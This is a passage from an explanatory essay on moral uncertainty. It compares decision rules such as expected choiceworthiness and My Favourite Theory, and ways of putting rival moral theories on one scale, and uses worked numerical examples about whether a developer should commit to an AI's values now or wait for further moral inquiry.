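ECC stands for expected conditional choiceworthiness. If the ordinary theory is true, asking the oracle leads Rita to gamble, which is worth 48. If the risk-averse theory is true, asking leads her to keep the sticker, which is worth 32. The average is 40, so she should ask.

The invented example of the AI's values needs the same correction. Suppose again that the developer can commit to value set A, for an expected 60 points, or wait for an inquiry that is right 80 percent of the time. The inquiry has a 56 percent chance of selecting T1, so waiting gives the AI a 56 percent chance of getting A and a 44 percent chance of getting B. If each theory is applied to every case, including those in which the other is true, waiting scores 56 on T1 and 44 on T2. The average is 0.6 × 56 + 0.4 × 44 = 51.2, which is less than 60, and even an infallible inquiry would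 reach only 52. If each theory is applied only to the cases in which it is true, waiting scores 80 on both and on average. The formula for the value of moral information uses the second method, because it updates the credence in each theory on the inquiry's result before averaging. MEC therefore favors learning first only in its conditional form, though the two forms agree on any option whose results don't depend on which theory is true.

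### When caution makes information unwelcome

Russell also shows that a person who thinks risk aversion might be rational cannot always welcome both moral and factual information. Rico, who shares Rita's uncertainty about risk, can take a sure 23 or a gamble. If the ordinary theory is correct, the gamble also pays 23. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the payout depends on two coin tosses, with the same mix of prizes that the oracle offered Rita, which that theory values at 22. Rico should take the sure 23, because the gamble is no better on one theory and worse on the other.

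But suppose he could see the first coin before choosing. If it landed heads, the gamble would offer an even chance of 96 or nothing, which is worth 24 on the risk-averse theory. If it landed tails, the gamble would pay 32 for certain. He would gamble either way, so looking at the coin amounts to choosing the gamble, and he should refuse to look. Russell finds this conflict "quite puzzling" and does not say which kind of information should give way.

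The conflict arises only for people who take risk-averse theories seriously. A developer who is sure that expected value is the right way to handle risk, and unsure only about what is good, can welcome both kinds of information.

Harris looks for information that would be worth having on any reasonable attitude to risk, assuming only that nobody should value a gamble above its best possible outcome or below its worst. Free information is sure to pass this test only if, after every possible result, the person's best option would look at least as good as their best option does now. It can fail if one candidate moral theory is what Harris calls Worse, which ranks the options in the same order as the person does now but scores them all lower. Learning that Worse is true would be bad news and wouldn't change what the person does. Harris criticizes MacAskill and colleagues for arguing that moral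 information becomes more valuable as the stakes rise. If its value is negative, higher stakes make it less attractive.

Harris's theorem covers doubts about how to treat risk, not about what is valuable, because Harris thinks that people can only sometimes compare values across moral theories. But the theories in the two-theory example share a scale, so the same test is easy to apply. If the inquiry is right 80 percent of the time, the developer's best option would score 86 after a result for T1 and 73 after a result for T2, both above today's 60. If it is right 65 percent of the time, the scores would be 74 and 55. MEC still favors waiting, which is worth 65 on average, but a developer who judged every plan by its worst result would not wait, because 55 is below 60.

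Refusing to wait looks like a mistake, because waiting gives a 65 percent chance of 100 points and committing gives a 60 percent chance, with zero points otherwise. Harris also rejects such extreme caution, since it would lead a person to turn down perfect information that cost one cent.

### Why My Favourite Theory commits at once

Under My Favourite Theory, by contrast, the developer should commit to A immediately. The developer favors T1, and if T1 is true, committing to A scores 100 while waiting scores 80, because the inquiry has a 20 percent chance of leading the AI to the wrong values. A more reliable inquiry wouldn't change this, since waiting would still score only 99 if the inquiry were right 99 percent of the time. A developer who favored T2 would commit to B just as quickly, because further inquiry only adds risk when judged by either theory alone.

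MEC avoids this because it averages before choosing. Waiting scores 80 on both theories, which makes it second best on each, but it has the highest average. Dividing the drug was likewise the best choice for Susan, although neither theory ranked it first.

An infallible inquiry would score 100 on T1, the same as committing to A. My Favourite Theory would then be indifferent between the two, even though waiting is 100 points better on T2 and no worse on T1. Russell argues that anyone who thinks it worthwhile to learn the moral truth must reject this indifference, and so must give every theory they take seriously at least enough weight to break ties. A version of My Favourite Theory could let the less likely theories break ties, but it would still commit at once if the inquiry had any chance of error or the delay lowered the T1 score at all. Russell shows that even this version fails if partial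 moral information is also always worth having. That stronger principle requires a rule that adds up scores from the different theories, much as MEC does.

Defenders of My Favourite Theory could accept all this, since their rule already gives no weight to the stakes on less likely theories in other cases. Johan Gustafsson, who defended the rule with Olle Torpman in 2014, later found an objection that is harder for them to dismiss because it does not depend on comparing stakes across theories.

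Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, considers a person who is evenly split between two theories, here P and Q, and is about to read a new argument that will favor one of them. Suppose it will raise their credence in that theory to 0.6. They will then choose between a bold option and a safe one, with these scores:

| Theory the new argument favors | Option | Score on P | Score on Q |
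|---|---|---|---|
| P | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| P | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Q | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| Q | Safe | 4 | 4 |

Whichever theory the argument favors, the bold option is better on that theory, so My Favourite Theory recommends it. But if P is true, the argument has a 0.6 chance of favoring P, so always picking the bold option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always picking the safe option gives 4. The figures are the same if Q is true. Following My Favourite Theory at each step is therefore worse on both theories than always picking the safe option.

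In this case free moral information does harm, because the person would do better according to both theories by binding themselves to the safe option before reading the argument. How much a developer gains by deferring therefore depends partly on which rule whoever decides later will use.

The scores change with the news, which may seem odd, but the result is similar in a longer version Gustafsson gives, where an independent coin toss sets the stakes. With the same shift in credence, following the favorite gives 5.3 on both theories and always playing safe gives 6. The objection also applies to choosing the option most likely to be right, and to voting rules and rescaling methods that depend only on the options currently available. Without comparing the stakes, such a rule treats each choice as a simple disagreement in which one side has slightly more support, and it is hard to see how it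 could do anything but follow the favorite.

One reply is to choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, since the always-bold plan wouldn't be the best choice then under either theory. But Gustafsson objects that this means ignoring new moral evidence, and that nothing makes the starting point special. Following MEC avoids the trap as long as the exchange rate between the theories stays the same throughout. If a point on P counts the same as a point on Q, the bold option averages 3.4 at each choice and the safe one averages 4. Gustafsson suspects that any such exchange rate is arbitrary but thinks MEC may still be the best rule available. His argument is a strong case against My Favourite Theory, but it doesn't show which exchange rate a developer should use.

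Gustafsson responds to the complaint that My Favourite Theory depends on how one counts theories. He proposes treating two theories as versions of one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. If the two variants of T1 will always agree in practice, they count as one theory with credence 0.6, and A remains the choice. If they might someday disagree, they count separately and T2 becomes the favorite. Gustafsson does not think this is a serious fault, but it means that a possible disagreement over some minor future choice could determine which values the AI gets today.

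### Learning over many choices

Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, reach a related result for a long series of choices. They treat moral intuitions as readings from an imperfect instrument. Each theory predicts what people will feel when they consider a case, and also how their intuitions are likely to go wrong. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better on one theory without being worse on another. Using earlier work by Desai, Critch and Russell on AI systems that serve several people, they prove that a policy is Pareto optimal only if every choice maximizes a weighted sum of the theories' expected scores, with these weights:

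weight of theory i = wᵢ × Pᵢ(the intuitions observed so far)

Here wᵢ is a fixed starting weight, and Pᵢ is the probability that theory i assigned to those intuitions. A theory loses influence when it predicts them badly. If the starting weights are credences, this is MEC with ordinary updating on evidence. In the AI example, suppose an inquiry that is right 80 percent of the time points to T2. T1 then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and T2 has 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the developer should choose B.

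My Favourite Theory generally fails the test if the favorite can change. While the first theory is the favorite, an agent may follow it on choices that matter little according to that theory but a great deal according to the second. The reverse may happen after the second theory becomes the favorite. Trading influence across these choices would have given better results according to both theories. Bargaining separately over each choice fails for a similar reason.

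A person who picks one theory at the start and never changes their mind passes, because they do as well as possible on that theory. A developer who commits to A today also passes, because A scores 100 on T1 and no option scores higher. The result therefore constrains people who plan to keep learning but doesn't give anyone a reason to start learning.

Hänni and Popper also warn against counting the same evidence twice. A person who feels that eating meat for dinner is wrong learns very little more from feeling that a late-night snack of meat is wrong too, because the same bias could explain both reactions. A long moral inquiry may therefore add little to a short one if it relies on the same intuitions.

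### If moral uncertainty should not guide action

Some philosophers think this whole search for a rule is misguided. In their view, what a person ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on how confident they are in each. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, defends this view tentatively, drawing on work by Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson. (MITE, for "maximize intertheoretic expectation", is his name for MEC.)

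His best argument starts from the reasons for taking factual uncertainty into account. Suppose someone gives a friend with a headache what look like painkillers, and they turn out to be rat poison. The giver had no way of knowing, needed advice they could act on, and is not to blame. These are good reasons to recognize a sense of "ought" that depends on what people believe about the facts. Hedden argues that they may not extend to moral beliefs:

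- **Access to the truth.** If people can discover basic moral truths by reasoning alone, as he finds plausible, those truths are never out of reach in the way the contents of a pill bottle can be.
- **Guidance.** Hedden agrees with Weatherson that hedging shows an unhealthy concern with rightness as such, so a good person would not look for advice on how to do it.
- **Blame.** Harman's example is a protester who sincerely believes that it is right to yell at women outside an abortion clinic. If the belief is false, she thinks, the protester is still to blame for the distress. Hedden adds that even if moral ignorance did excuse people, it would not follow that they had done what they ought. A brutal childhood can excuse violence without making it right.

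The first point is the weakest. Even if the truth is accessible in principle, a developer who must choose today has to allow for what they have not yet worked out, as does someone betting on a digit of π. The point about blame has more force, but it concerns what others will forgive rather than what the developer should do. Hedden also admits that Harman's view is less convincing when the stakes are lower or the error is less glaring.

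Russell's reply applies to the view as a whole. If only the true theory matters and T1 is true, the developer has no reason to prefer an infallible inquiry to committing to A today, since both score 100. Anyone who thinks the developer should take the free and infallible answer must therefore think that the other theories also matter. The reply will not persuade a skeptic who is willing to say that the developer simply ought to choose A.

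Hedden also doubts that MEC can accommodate every serious moral theory. Many theories make giving to charity admirable but optional. If giving scored higher than saving the money on such a theory, MEC would make giving a duty even for someone certain that it was optional. If the two scored the same, a tiny credence in mild egoism would make saving the right choice, however confident the person was that giving was better. This is a gap in MEC, although it matters less for a choice between theories that each demand the best available future.

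People can also doubt any rule for handling moral doubt, which seems to call for a further rule, and so on without end. Harris answers that a person always faces a choice between deciding now and deliberating further, and should keep deliberating only while it seems worth the effort. For example, nobody should work through endless levels of theory before picking up a five-cent coin. Russell accepts that the correct rule applies even to people who don't know what it is, and that they may have no way to find out.

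Skeptics can still support deferral. Hedden objects to hedging, but not to thinking longer. He says people often have ordinary reasons to deliberate about important matters, and that the true theory will often favor deliberation because deliberating tends to bring people closer to the truth. In the two-theory example, whether the true theory favors waiting depends on what the developer would otherwise do. If T1 is true, a developer about to commit to A should go ahead, while one about to commit to B should wait.

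The case for waiting is clearer for a regulator who cannot choose the values but can decide when developers may fix them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that whichever theory is true, developers pick the right values 60 percent of the time if they choose today and 80 percent of the time if they wait for the inquiry. Waiting does better under both theories, so the regulator can require it without weighing one theory against the other.

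Skeptics also agree that people should take factual uncertainty into account, and Good's theorem in its original form covers this kind of uncertainty. The best values for an AI may depend on whether insects can suffer, or on how people would live under a given set of values. A skeptic who maximizes expected value on the true moral theory can postpone the choice to learn such facts. But to know how much waiting these doubts justify, the skeptic would have to separate the factual part of the doubts from the moral part, which is hard in cases like Sophie's.

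## How different moral theories are put on one scale

MEC gives an answer only after someone has decided how much a point on one moral theory's scale weighs against a point on another's, and the theories themselves don't determine this. Suppose that, according to some theory, the second-best of three outcomes is exactly as choiceworthy as a fair coin toss between the best and the worst. It then lies halfway between them, so the scores 100, 50 and 0 represent the theory correctly, but so do 10, 5 and 0, or 1,007, 507 and 7. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every score, doesn't change the theory's ranking of options and gambles, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature.

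Adding a constant to one theory's scores doesn't change how MEC ranks the options, because it raises every option equally, but multiplying the scores can. In the invented example of the AI's values, value set A had an expected score of 60 and B had 40. If the developer writes T2's scores on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead, A still has 60 but B has 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. B ranks higher whenever a point on T2 counts for more than 1.5 points on T1. Without a shared unit the average is meaningless, and *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens it to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

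In philosophy, an intertheoretic comparison is a claim about how much is at stake on one theory relative to another. A normalization is a rule that puts the theories' numbers on one scale.

### The vegetarian example

In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Harry chooses between chicken and a vegetarian meal. On the view they call Ordinary Morality, a unit of human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as a unit of animal welfare. Harry also takes seriously a rival view on which they matter equally. In deliberately crude numbers, the chicken would give him 0.01 units of welfare and reduce animal welfare by 1 unit. The vegetarian meal would give him 0.001 units and harm no animals.

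A person can move from Ordinary Morality to the rival view either by raising the value they assign to animals to match the value they had assigned to people, or by lowering the value they assign to people to match the value they had assigned to animals.

| Option | Ordinary Morality | Equality, with animals raised to the human level | Equality, with humans lowered to the animal level |
|---|---|---|---|
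| Chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Vegetarian meal | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| No meal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two equality columns differ only by a factor of 10,000, so anyone certain of equality would order the vegetarian meal on either version. But Harry is unsure, and the version determines how confident in equality he must be before he should avoid the chicken. The threshold is 0.9 percent if equality raises the value of animals and 98.9 percent if it lowers the value of humans.

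MacAskill and colleagues think a person may reasonably give credence to either version. They point out that philosophers who used moral uncertainty to argue for vegetarianism had assumed, without saying so, the version that raises the moral value of animals. A similar ambiguity arises for anyone who doubts that killing is worse than letting die. They may suspect that letting die is as bad as they had thought killing was, or that killing is only as bad as they had thought letting die was.

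### The skeptics

Some philosophers conclude that different moral theories cannot be put on one scale. James Hudson argued in 1989 that the units of different theories must be incomparable, which makes hedging between the theories impossible. Edward Gracely thought that weighing rival theories was meaningless and that people should act on the theory most likely to be right. Derek Parfit called the problem "fatal" for attempts to say how people should act under moral uncertainty.

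Their most general argument starts from the point that a moral theory's unit of value is arbitrary. If a theory consists only of its ranking of options and gambles, nothing in it determines whether its unit is larger or smaller than another theory's.

They can also point to particular pairs of theories, such as total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by their average welfare. Suppose someone puts the two on one scale by assuming they have equal stakes in a world with only one person. In a world of billions, one person's welfare hardly affects the average, so the total view will settle almost every decision about population. If the two are assumed to have equal stakes at a population of 10¹⁰⁰ instead, the average view will settle almost every decision. It is hard to see why any one population size should be the right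 one to use.

People do seem to compare how wrong an act is under different moral views. It makes sense to say that Laura once thought stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous, although this compares two moral outlooks. A skeptic could answer that this only means stealing now ranks lower on Laura's list of acts. However, ranks alone wouldn't explain why even a modest credence that chickens have rights seems to be a strong reason not to eat them. The general argument against comparing theories therefore proves too much, because it would also rule out comparisons that seem to make sense. The particular cases skeptics cite show at most that some pairs of theories can't be compared.

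The two remaining problems are how to make decisions when theories have no common scale and what makes a comparison between theories true when they do.

### Equal influence for each theory

When no comparison between theories exists, a natural aim is to make each theory's influence depend only on its credence. To do this, Ted Lockhart proposed a rule that treats each theory's best available option as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad. He compared it to counting every qualified voter's vote equally, however strongly each voter feels.

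Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice of range was arbitrary. Lockhart could just as well have equalized the gap between the best option and the average one. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for equalizing the variance instead, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. To apply their rule, one replaces each score with

(CWᵢ(A) − mean of CWᵢ) / standard deviation of CWᵢ

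where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

They have two arguments that this is what equal influence means:

- **Distance from indifference.** A theory that gave every option the same score would never affect a decision. If each theory is a point whose coordinates are its scores, its distance from the nearest such indifferent theory grows in step with its standard deviation. Equal distances therefore require equal variances.
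- **The value of a little more credence.** Suppose nobody knows how credence will be divided among theories, and credence in one theory rises slightly. The resulting decisions will on average be somewhat better as that theory measures it. Cotton-Barratt proved that only equal variances make this improvement the same size for every theory.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose the developer in the invented example can also choose value set C, which scores 50 on T1 and 100 on T2, or D, which scores 50 on T1 and 0 on T2. Scores on both theories already range from 0 to 100, so equalizing the ranges changes nothing. But the variances differ. On T1, two of the options score the mean of 50, so the variance is 1,250 and the standard deviation is 35.4. On T2, every option is 50 points from the mean, so the variance is 2,500 and the standard deviation is 50.

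| Value set | Score on T1 | Score on T2 | Expected score, equal ranges | T1, equal variances | T2, equal variances | Expected score, equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 60 | 1.41 | −1 | 0.45 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 40 | −1.41 | 1 | −0.45 |
| C | 50 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| D | 50 | 0 | 30 | 0 | −1 | −0.40 |

Range normalization selects C, and variance normalization selects A. T2 rates every option as either good or bad, with nothing in between, and equalizing the ranges gives such theories extra weight.

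MacAskill and colleagues show that giving moral theories equal ranges can have extreme results. In their example, a murderer is at the door, and a person can save her family by lying. She has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lies and 99 percent in a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people into lives of agony to saving ten billion lives. If the two theories have equal ranges, one lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. She therefore shouldn't lie, and this would hold even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 percent.

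Under range normalization, removing an option that nobody should choose can also change which option is chosen. C is better than B on T1 and equally good on T2, so B is never worth choosing. But if B becomes unavailable, T1's scores run only from 50 to 100. Stretching them back to the full range gives A 100 and C 0 on T1. The expected scores are then 60 for A and 40 for C, so the choice switches from C to A.

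Because the exchange rate between theories changes with the available options, Lockhart's rule can lead a person into Gustafsson's trap, a series of choices that is worse than some alternative according to every theory. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, calls this one of the rule's fatal drawbacks.

Variance normalization has a related weakness: its result depends on how one counts options. Suppose B is really two nearly identical value sets with the same scores. The standard deviation of T1 rises to 37.4 and that of T2 falls to 49.0. After normalization and weighting, A's lead over C on T1 is 0.6 × 50 / 37.4 = 0.80, and C's lead over A on T2 is 0.4 × 100 / 49.0 = 0.82. C now wins, although the only change was to count one bad option as two.

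MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two halves of B together count for as much as B did. But someone then has to say how large a share of the possibilities each option takes up, which may be easy for two ways of flipping the same switch but is much harder for the values an AI could have.

A broader version of either rule would use every conceivable option, so the exchange rate would stay the same from one choice to the next. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, partly because nobody could calculate the broad one. They accept that, under it, removing an option can change which of the others is best. They don't think this makes the rule inconsistent, because it is only meant as a way to make choices when there is no fact about how much is at stake on each theory.

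### Theories that only rank

Some theories may only rank acts, with no unit for how much worse one act is than another. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it probably makes no sense to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. Such a theory has no meaningful range or variance.

MacAskill and colleagues use a voting method, the Borda rule, for these theories. Under each theory, an option gains one point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it. Its overall score is the average of its points across the theories, weighted by the credence in each theory.

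In one example, Julia is a judge who is very confident that a man on trial for murder is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him today. If she orders a retrial, he will go free later, with much less risk of a riot.

| Theory | Julia's credence | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
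| A duty-based theory | 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

Under My Favourite Theory, Julia should convict. Under the Borda rule, the retrial scores 0.68 points, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60, so a retrial wins. This seems right, because every theory ranks a retrial first or second, while theories with a combined 65 percent of her credence rank conviction last.

Experts on voting often prefer methods that elect an option whenever it would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods because, under them, becoming more confident in a theory can lead to a choice that is worse according to that theory. The best-known weakness of the Borda rule is that voters can gain by lying about their preferences. That doesn't matter here, because the rankings come from moral theories rather than voters.

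The Borda rule's main weakness is that it ignores how large the gaps between options are. Suppose a person is evenly split between two theories, and three options score 10, 9 and 0 on one and 0, 90 and 100 on the other. Under the Borda rule the three options tie, although the second is nearly the best on both theories. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use the rule only for theories that just rank options. When a person also takes seriously theories that score options in their own units, the researchers scale the Borda points to have the same variance as those theories' scores.

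*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether anyone should believe a moral theory that only ranks options. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't imply that the bombing is much worse than either gift, which is absurd. The paper suggests that the theories people have in mind probably do contain some information about how much better one option is than another, though not enough to fix exact numbers. It represents this information with ranges, just as the latitude of Chile is best given as 17 to 56 degrees south. This avoids inventing precision, but if a theory really did only rank options, the decision rules that could still handle it would rule out little more than options that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

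### One scale for all theories

Equal influence is a poor guide to how theories compare when a comparison does exist. Suppose one form of utilitarianism counts only humans and another counts every sentient creature, with an animal's life worth half a human's. The natural assumption is that human lives are worth the same on both:

| World | Humans only | All sentient creatures | All sentient creatures, after equalizing ranges |
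|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Equalizing the ranges makes human lives worth only a fifth as much on the broader theory as on the narrower one, simply because the broader theory also values something else. A person who came to care about animals would have to lower their estimate of how much people matter. Equalizing the variances has a similar effect.

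MacAskill and colleagues propose instead that choiceworthiness is an absolute quantity, as mass is on one philosophical account. On that account, a universe in which everything had twice the mass would differ from ours, even though the ratios between masses would be the same. Likewise, two moral theories could agree on every ranking and every ratio even if twice as much were at stake according to one as according to the other.

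They illustrate this with a woman who values her family and friends more than strangers and then comes to think that everyone matters equally. She may have decided that personal ties add no value, in which case her friends matter less than she had believed. Or she may have decided that she should treat everyone as family, in which case strangers matter more. Both changes leave her a utilitarian with the same ranking of options. But it would be fitting for her to feel disappointed after the first change and newly close to other people after the second. If she also had some credence in a non-utilitarian theory, the two changes would lead her to different decisions.

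This account explains what a comparison could mean, but not how to find the right one. To ask how T1 compares with T2 is now to ask how to divide one's credence among endlessly many versions of each theory, which have the same rankings but different stakes. MacAskill and colleagues think people should answer this as they answer other moral questions, using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments.

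When the developer is uncertain about a theory's scale, versions with higher stakes have more influence than their credence alone would give them. Suppose the developer splits the 0.4 credence in T2 evenly between a version on which B scores 100 and one on which it scores 300. B's expected score is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 300 = 80, which beats A's 60. In extreme cases, this influence leads to the problem known as fanaticism.

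### Comparison through shared principles

A more modest approach ties two theories together through something they have in common. Ross and Sepielli suggested an early version of this, which fails. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, both imply that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one. The early version therefore treats the value of saving one person as the same on both theories.

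Suppose, however, that the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. The exchange rate between prioritarianism and utilitarianism then depends on the age of the person whose life is extended. Giving nine more years to a person aged 16 adds √25 − √16 = 1 unit of value under prioritarianism and 9 under utilitarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. For a person aged 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

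Tarsney looks for shared content instead of matching ratios. Clara is sure that pleasure is valuable but unsure whether beauty is too. She gives credence p to a theory on which only pleasure counts and 1 − p to a theory on which both do. She has no doubts about how much pleasure matters, and the second theory includes a rate of exchange between pleasure and beauty. If she measures beauty in units that are each worth one unit of pleasure on that theory, the expected value of an option is

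EV = pleasure + (1 − p) × beauty

With p = 0.7, for example, an option with 10 units of pleasure and 20 of beauty is worth 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16.

Tarsney calls a group of theories that can be compared in this way a comparability class. The theories in a class need not aim to maximize anything. Suppose David believes that an absolute prohibition applies whenever an act is more likely than not to violate it. The only way he can stop Thomas from killing ten innocent people is to kill Thomas. David thinks there is a 0.7 probability that Thomas is acting innocently, and a 0.6 probability that it is wrong to kill an innocent person who poses a threat. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that killing Thomas would violate a prohibition is 0.42. That is less than one half, so David may kill Thomas, and he can work this out without comparing any units.

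Simone's case is harder. She is unsure whether to be a classical utilitarian or to give people below a certain level of welfare twice the weight of people above it. Compared with utilitarianism, the second theory could mean that the badly off count double or that the well off count half. Tarsney suggests looking at the reasons behind that theory. If deprivation is an evil in addition to the suffering it causes, the badly off count for more than they do under utilitarianism. If people who already have enough can't demand equal concern from others, the well off count for less. Even if neither reason applies, it is plausible that the badly off matter between one and two times as much as they do under utilitarianism, which is enough to settle many of her choices.

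MacAskill and colleagues object that comparing theories by their shared content can give conflicting answers. Suppose a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on another, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on a third. The first two theories together imply that a unit of beauty is worth one unit of pleasure, which conflicts with the third. Tarsney's account requires the person to have some belief that explains the difference. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this assumes the comparisons that skeptics doubt.

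Tarsney concedes that comparability classes may be few and small. They would then give little help to a developer choosing between utilitarian values and values based on rights. But he argues that people should still compare theories where they can. Some people think that duties to country and family are incomparable, but that is no reason for investors to stop calculating expected returns. At worst, he thinks, people should average within each class and then use some other rule, such as a best guess, to choose between classes.

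### Comparisons built from choices

In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) first asks what a comparison between moral theories could mean. If someone says that saving Edward is 3.7 times as good as saving Charlotte, the claim is unclear until they explain it. They might mean that saving ten people like Edward is as good as saving thirty-seven people like Charlotte. Comparisons between theories need an explanation too, and Riedener's is constructivist. On this account, the exchange rate between theories depends on what it would be reasonable for a morally uncertain person to choose, and is not an independent fact for them to discover.

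In one example, Raphael can use a pill to relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey called Baldwin. He is unsure whether human interests take priority. Suppose it would be reasonable for him to be indifferent between the two options if he had 0.75 credence that human interests take priority. The stakes on the view that favors Baldwin must then be three times as large as on the view that favors Martha, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3.

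MacAskill and colleagues think this gets the explanation backwards. Suppose Kate has 20 percent credence in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of her money to the very poor. It seems right for her to give, but only because much more would be at stake if Singer were right, so the comparison of stakes has to come before the judgment about what she should do. Tarsney similarly objects that Ross's version of the approach doesn't explain why a unit on one theory's scale is worth a particular number of units on another's.

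A constructivist can reply that anyone who demands a deeper explanation is assuming hidden facts that constructivism does not rely on. The approach is also useful in practice, because a person can take an exchange rate from an easy choice and apply it to a hard one. It helps less when all the choices between two theories are hard.

### Doing without theories

Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that morally uncertain people need not compare theories at all. They can ask directly how choiceworthy each option really is, whatever the true moral theory may be, and average over the possible answers:

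E(A) = Σ_λ C(CW(A) = λ) × λ

Here λ is a possible degree of choiceworthiness, and C(CW(A) = λ) is the person's credence that λ is A's true degree. The numbers only need to measure the available options relative to one another. The developer would ask how much better A might be than B, and how likely each answer is, without first dividing their uncertainty between T1 and T2.

This suits the many people who have doubts about particular questions, such as how much animals matter, but have never worked out a complete moral theory. It also avoids converting one theory's numbers into another's. However, the developer still has to decide whether B's possible advantage over A is larger than A's possible advantage over B. If the only reason to think that B might be better is T2, they need some view of how much is at stake if T2 is true.

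## What the choice of scale implies for deferring

The choice of scale affects whether to wait at all, as well as which values look best. Let k be the number of T1 points that one T2 point is worth. In the invented example, value set B then scores 100k on T2. Everything else stays the same: the credences are 0.6 and 0.4, the inquiry is right 80 percent of the time, and waiting itself loses no value. Measured in T1 points, the options are worth:

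- Committing to A: 0.6 × 100 = 60
- Committing to B: 0.4 × 100k = 40k
- Waiting and following the verdict: 0.8 × (60 + 40k) = 48 + 32k

Waiting beats committing to A only if k is above 0.375, and beats committing to B only if k is below 6. Outside that range, one theory determines the choice even when the inquiry favors the other. If k is 10, for example, a verdict for T1 would raise the developer's credence in T1 to 0.86, but B would still be worth 143 and A only 86. The developer would choose B whatever the inquiry concluded, so under MEC, the developer should commit now if waiting has any downside.

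| k | Committing to A | Committing to B | Waiting | Gain from waiting | Gain from perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 4 | 60 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.375 | 60 | 15 | 60 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 60 | 96 | 36 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 120 | 144 | 24 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 240 | 240 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 | 60 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 60 |

If k were 10 and later deciders had to follow even a verdict too weak to matter, waiting would be worth only 368.

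The gain from waiting peaks at k = 1.5, where the two commitments tie, so even a weak verdict is useful. The peak stays in the same place if the developer measures everything in T2 points instead. Waiting is therefore most valuable when credence multiplied by stakes is equal for the two theories, which can happen even if one theory is clearly more probable.

Perfect information is still worth 60 points at k = 10, because there is a 0.6 chance that it would favor T1, in which case the developer would switch from B to A and gain 100. An imperfect inquiry is useful at that scale only if it is right more than 87 percent of the time. In general, its accuracy r must exceed the leading commitment's expected score divided by the sum of the two expected scores, which is 400 / 460 here.

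An inquiry that is right 60 percent of the time is useful only if k is between 1 and 2.25. At 80 percent accuracy, the highest k for which the inquiry is useful is 16 times the lowest. At 90 percent, it is 81 times the lowest, with k ranging from about 0.17 to 13.5. A developer who is unsure of the scale therefore needs a more accurate inquiry to justify waiting.

### Three views of a good future

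Serious moral views can differ in scale by far more than a factor of sixteen. In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a person who gives equal credence to three forms of utilitarianism. The first sets no limits on value, the second sets both an upper and a lower limit, and the third sets only an upper limit. The person compares four futures, including a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people now want.

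| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

In the table, the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same for every view. On that scale, common-sense utopia averages 0.533, so it is about as good as a 53 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 47 percent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this choice of scale arbitrary and compare it with two others. One of these gives every view the same variance over a fixed range of possible outcomes.

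The other method compares the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit both count suffering without limit, so it is natural to assume that they agree on how bad the worst future is. One point on the unbounded view is then worth 10,000 points on the view with only an upper limit. The two bounded views seem to agree about good futures, so their scores stay as they are.

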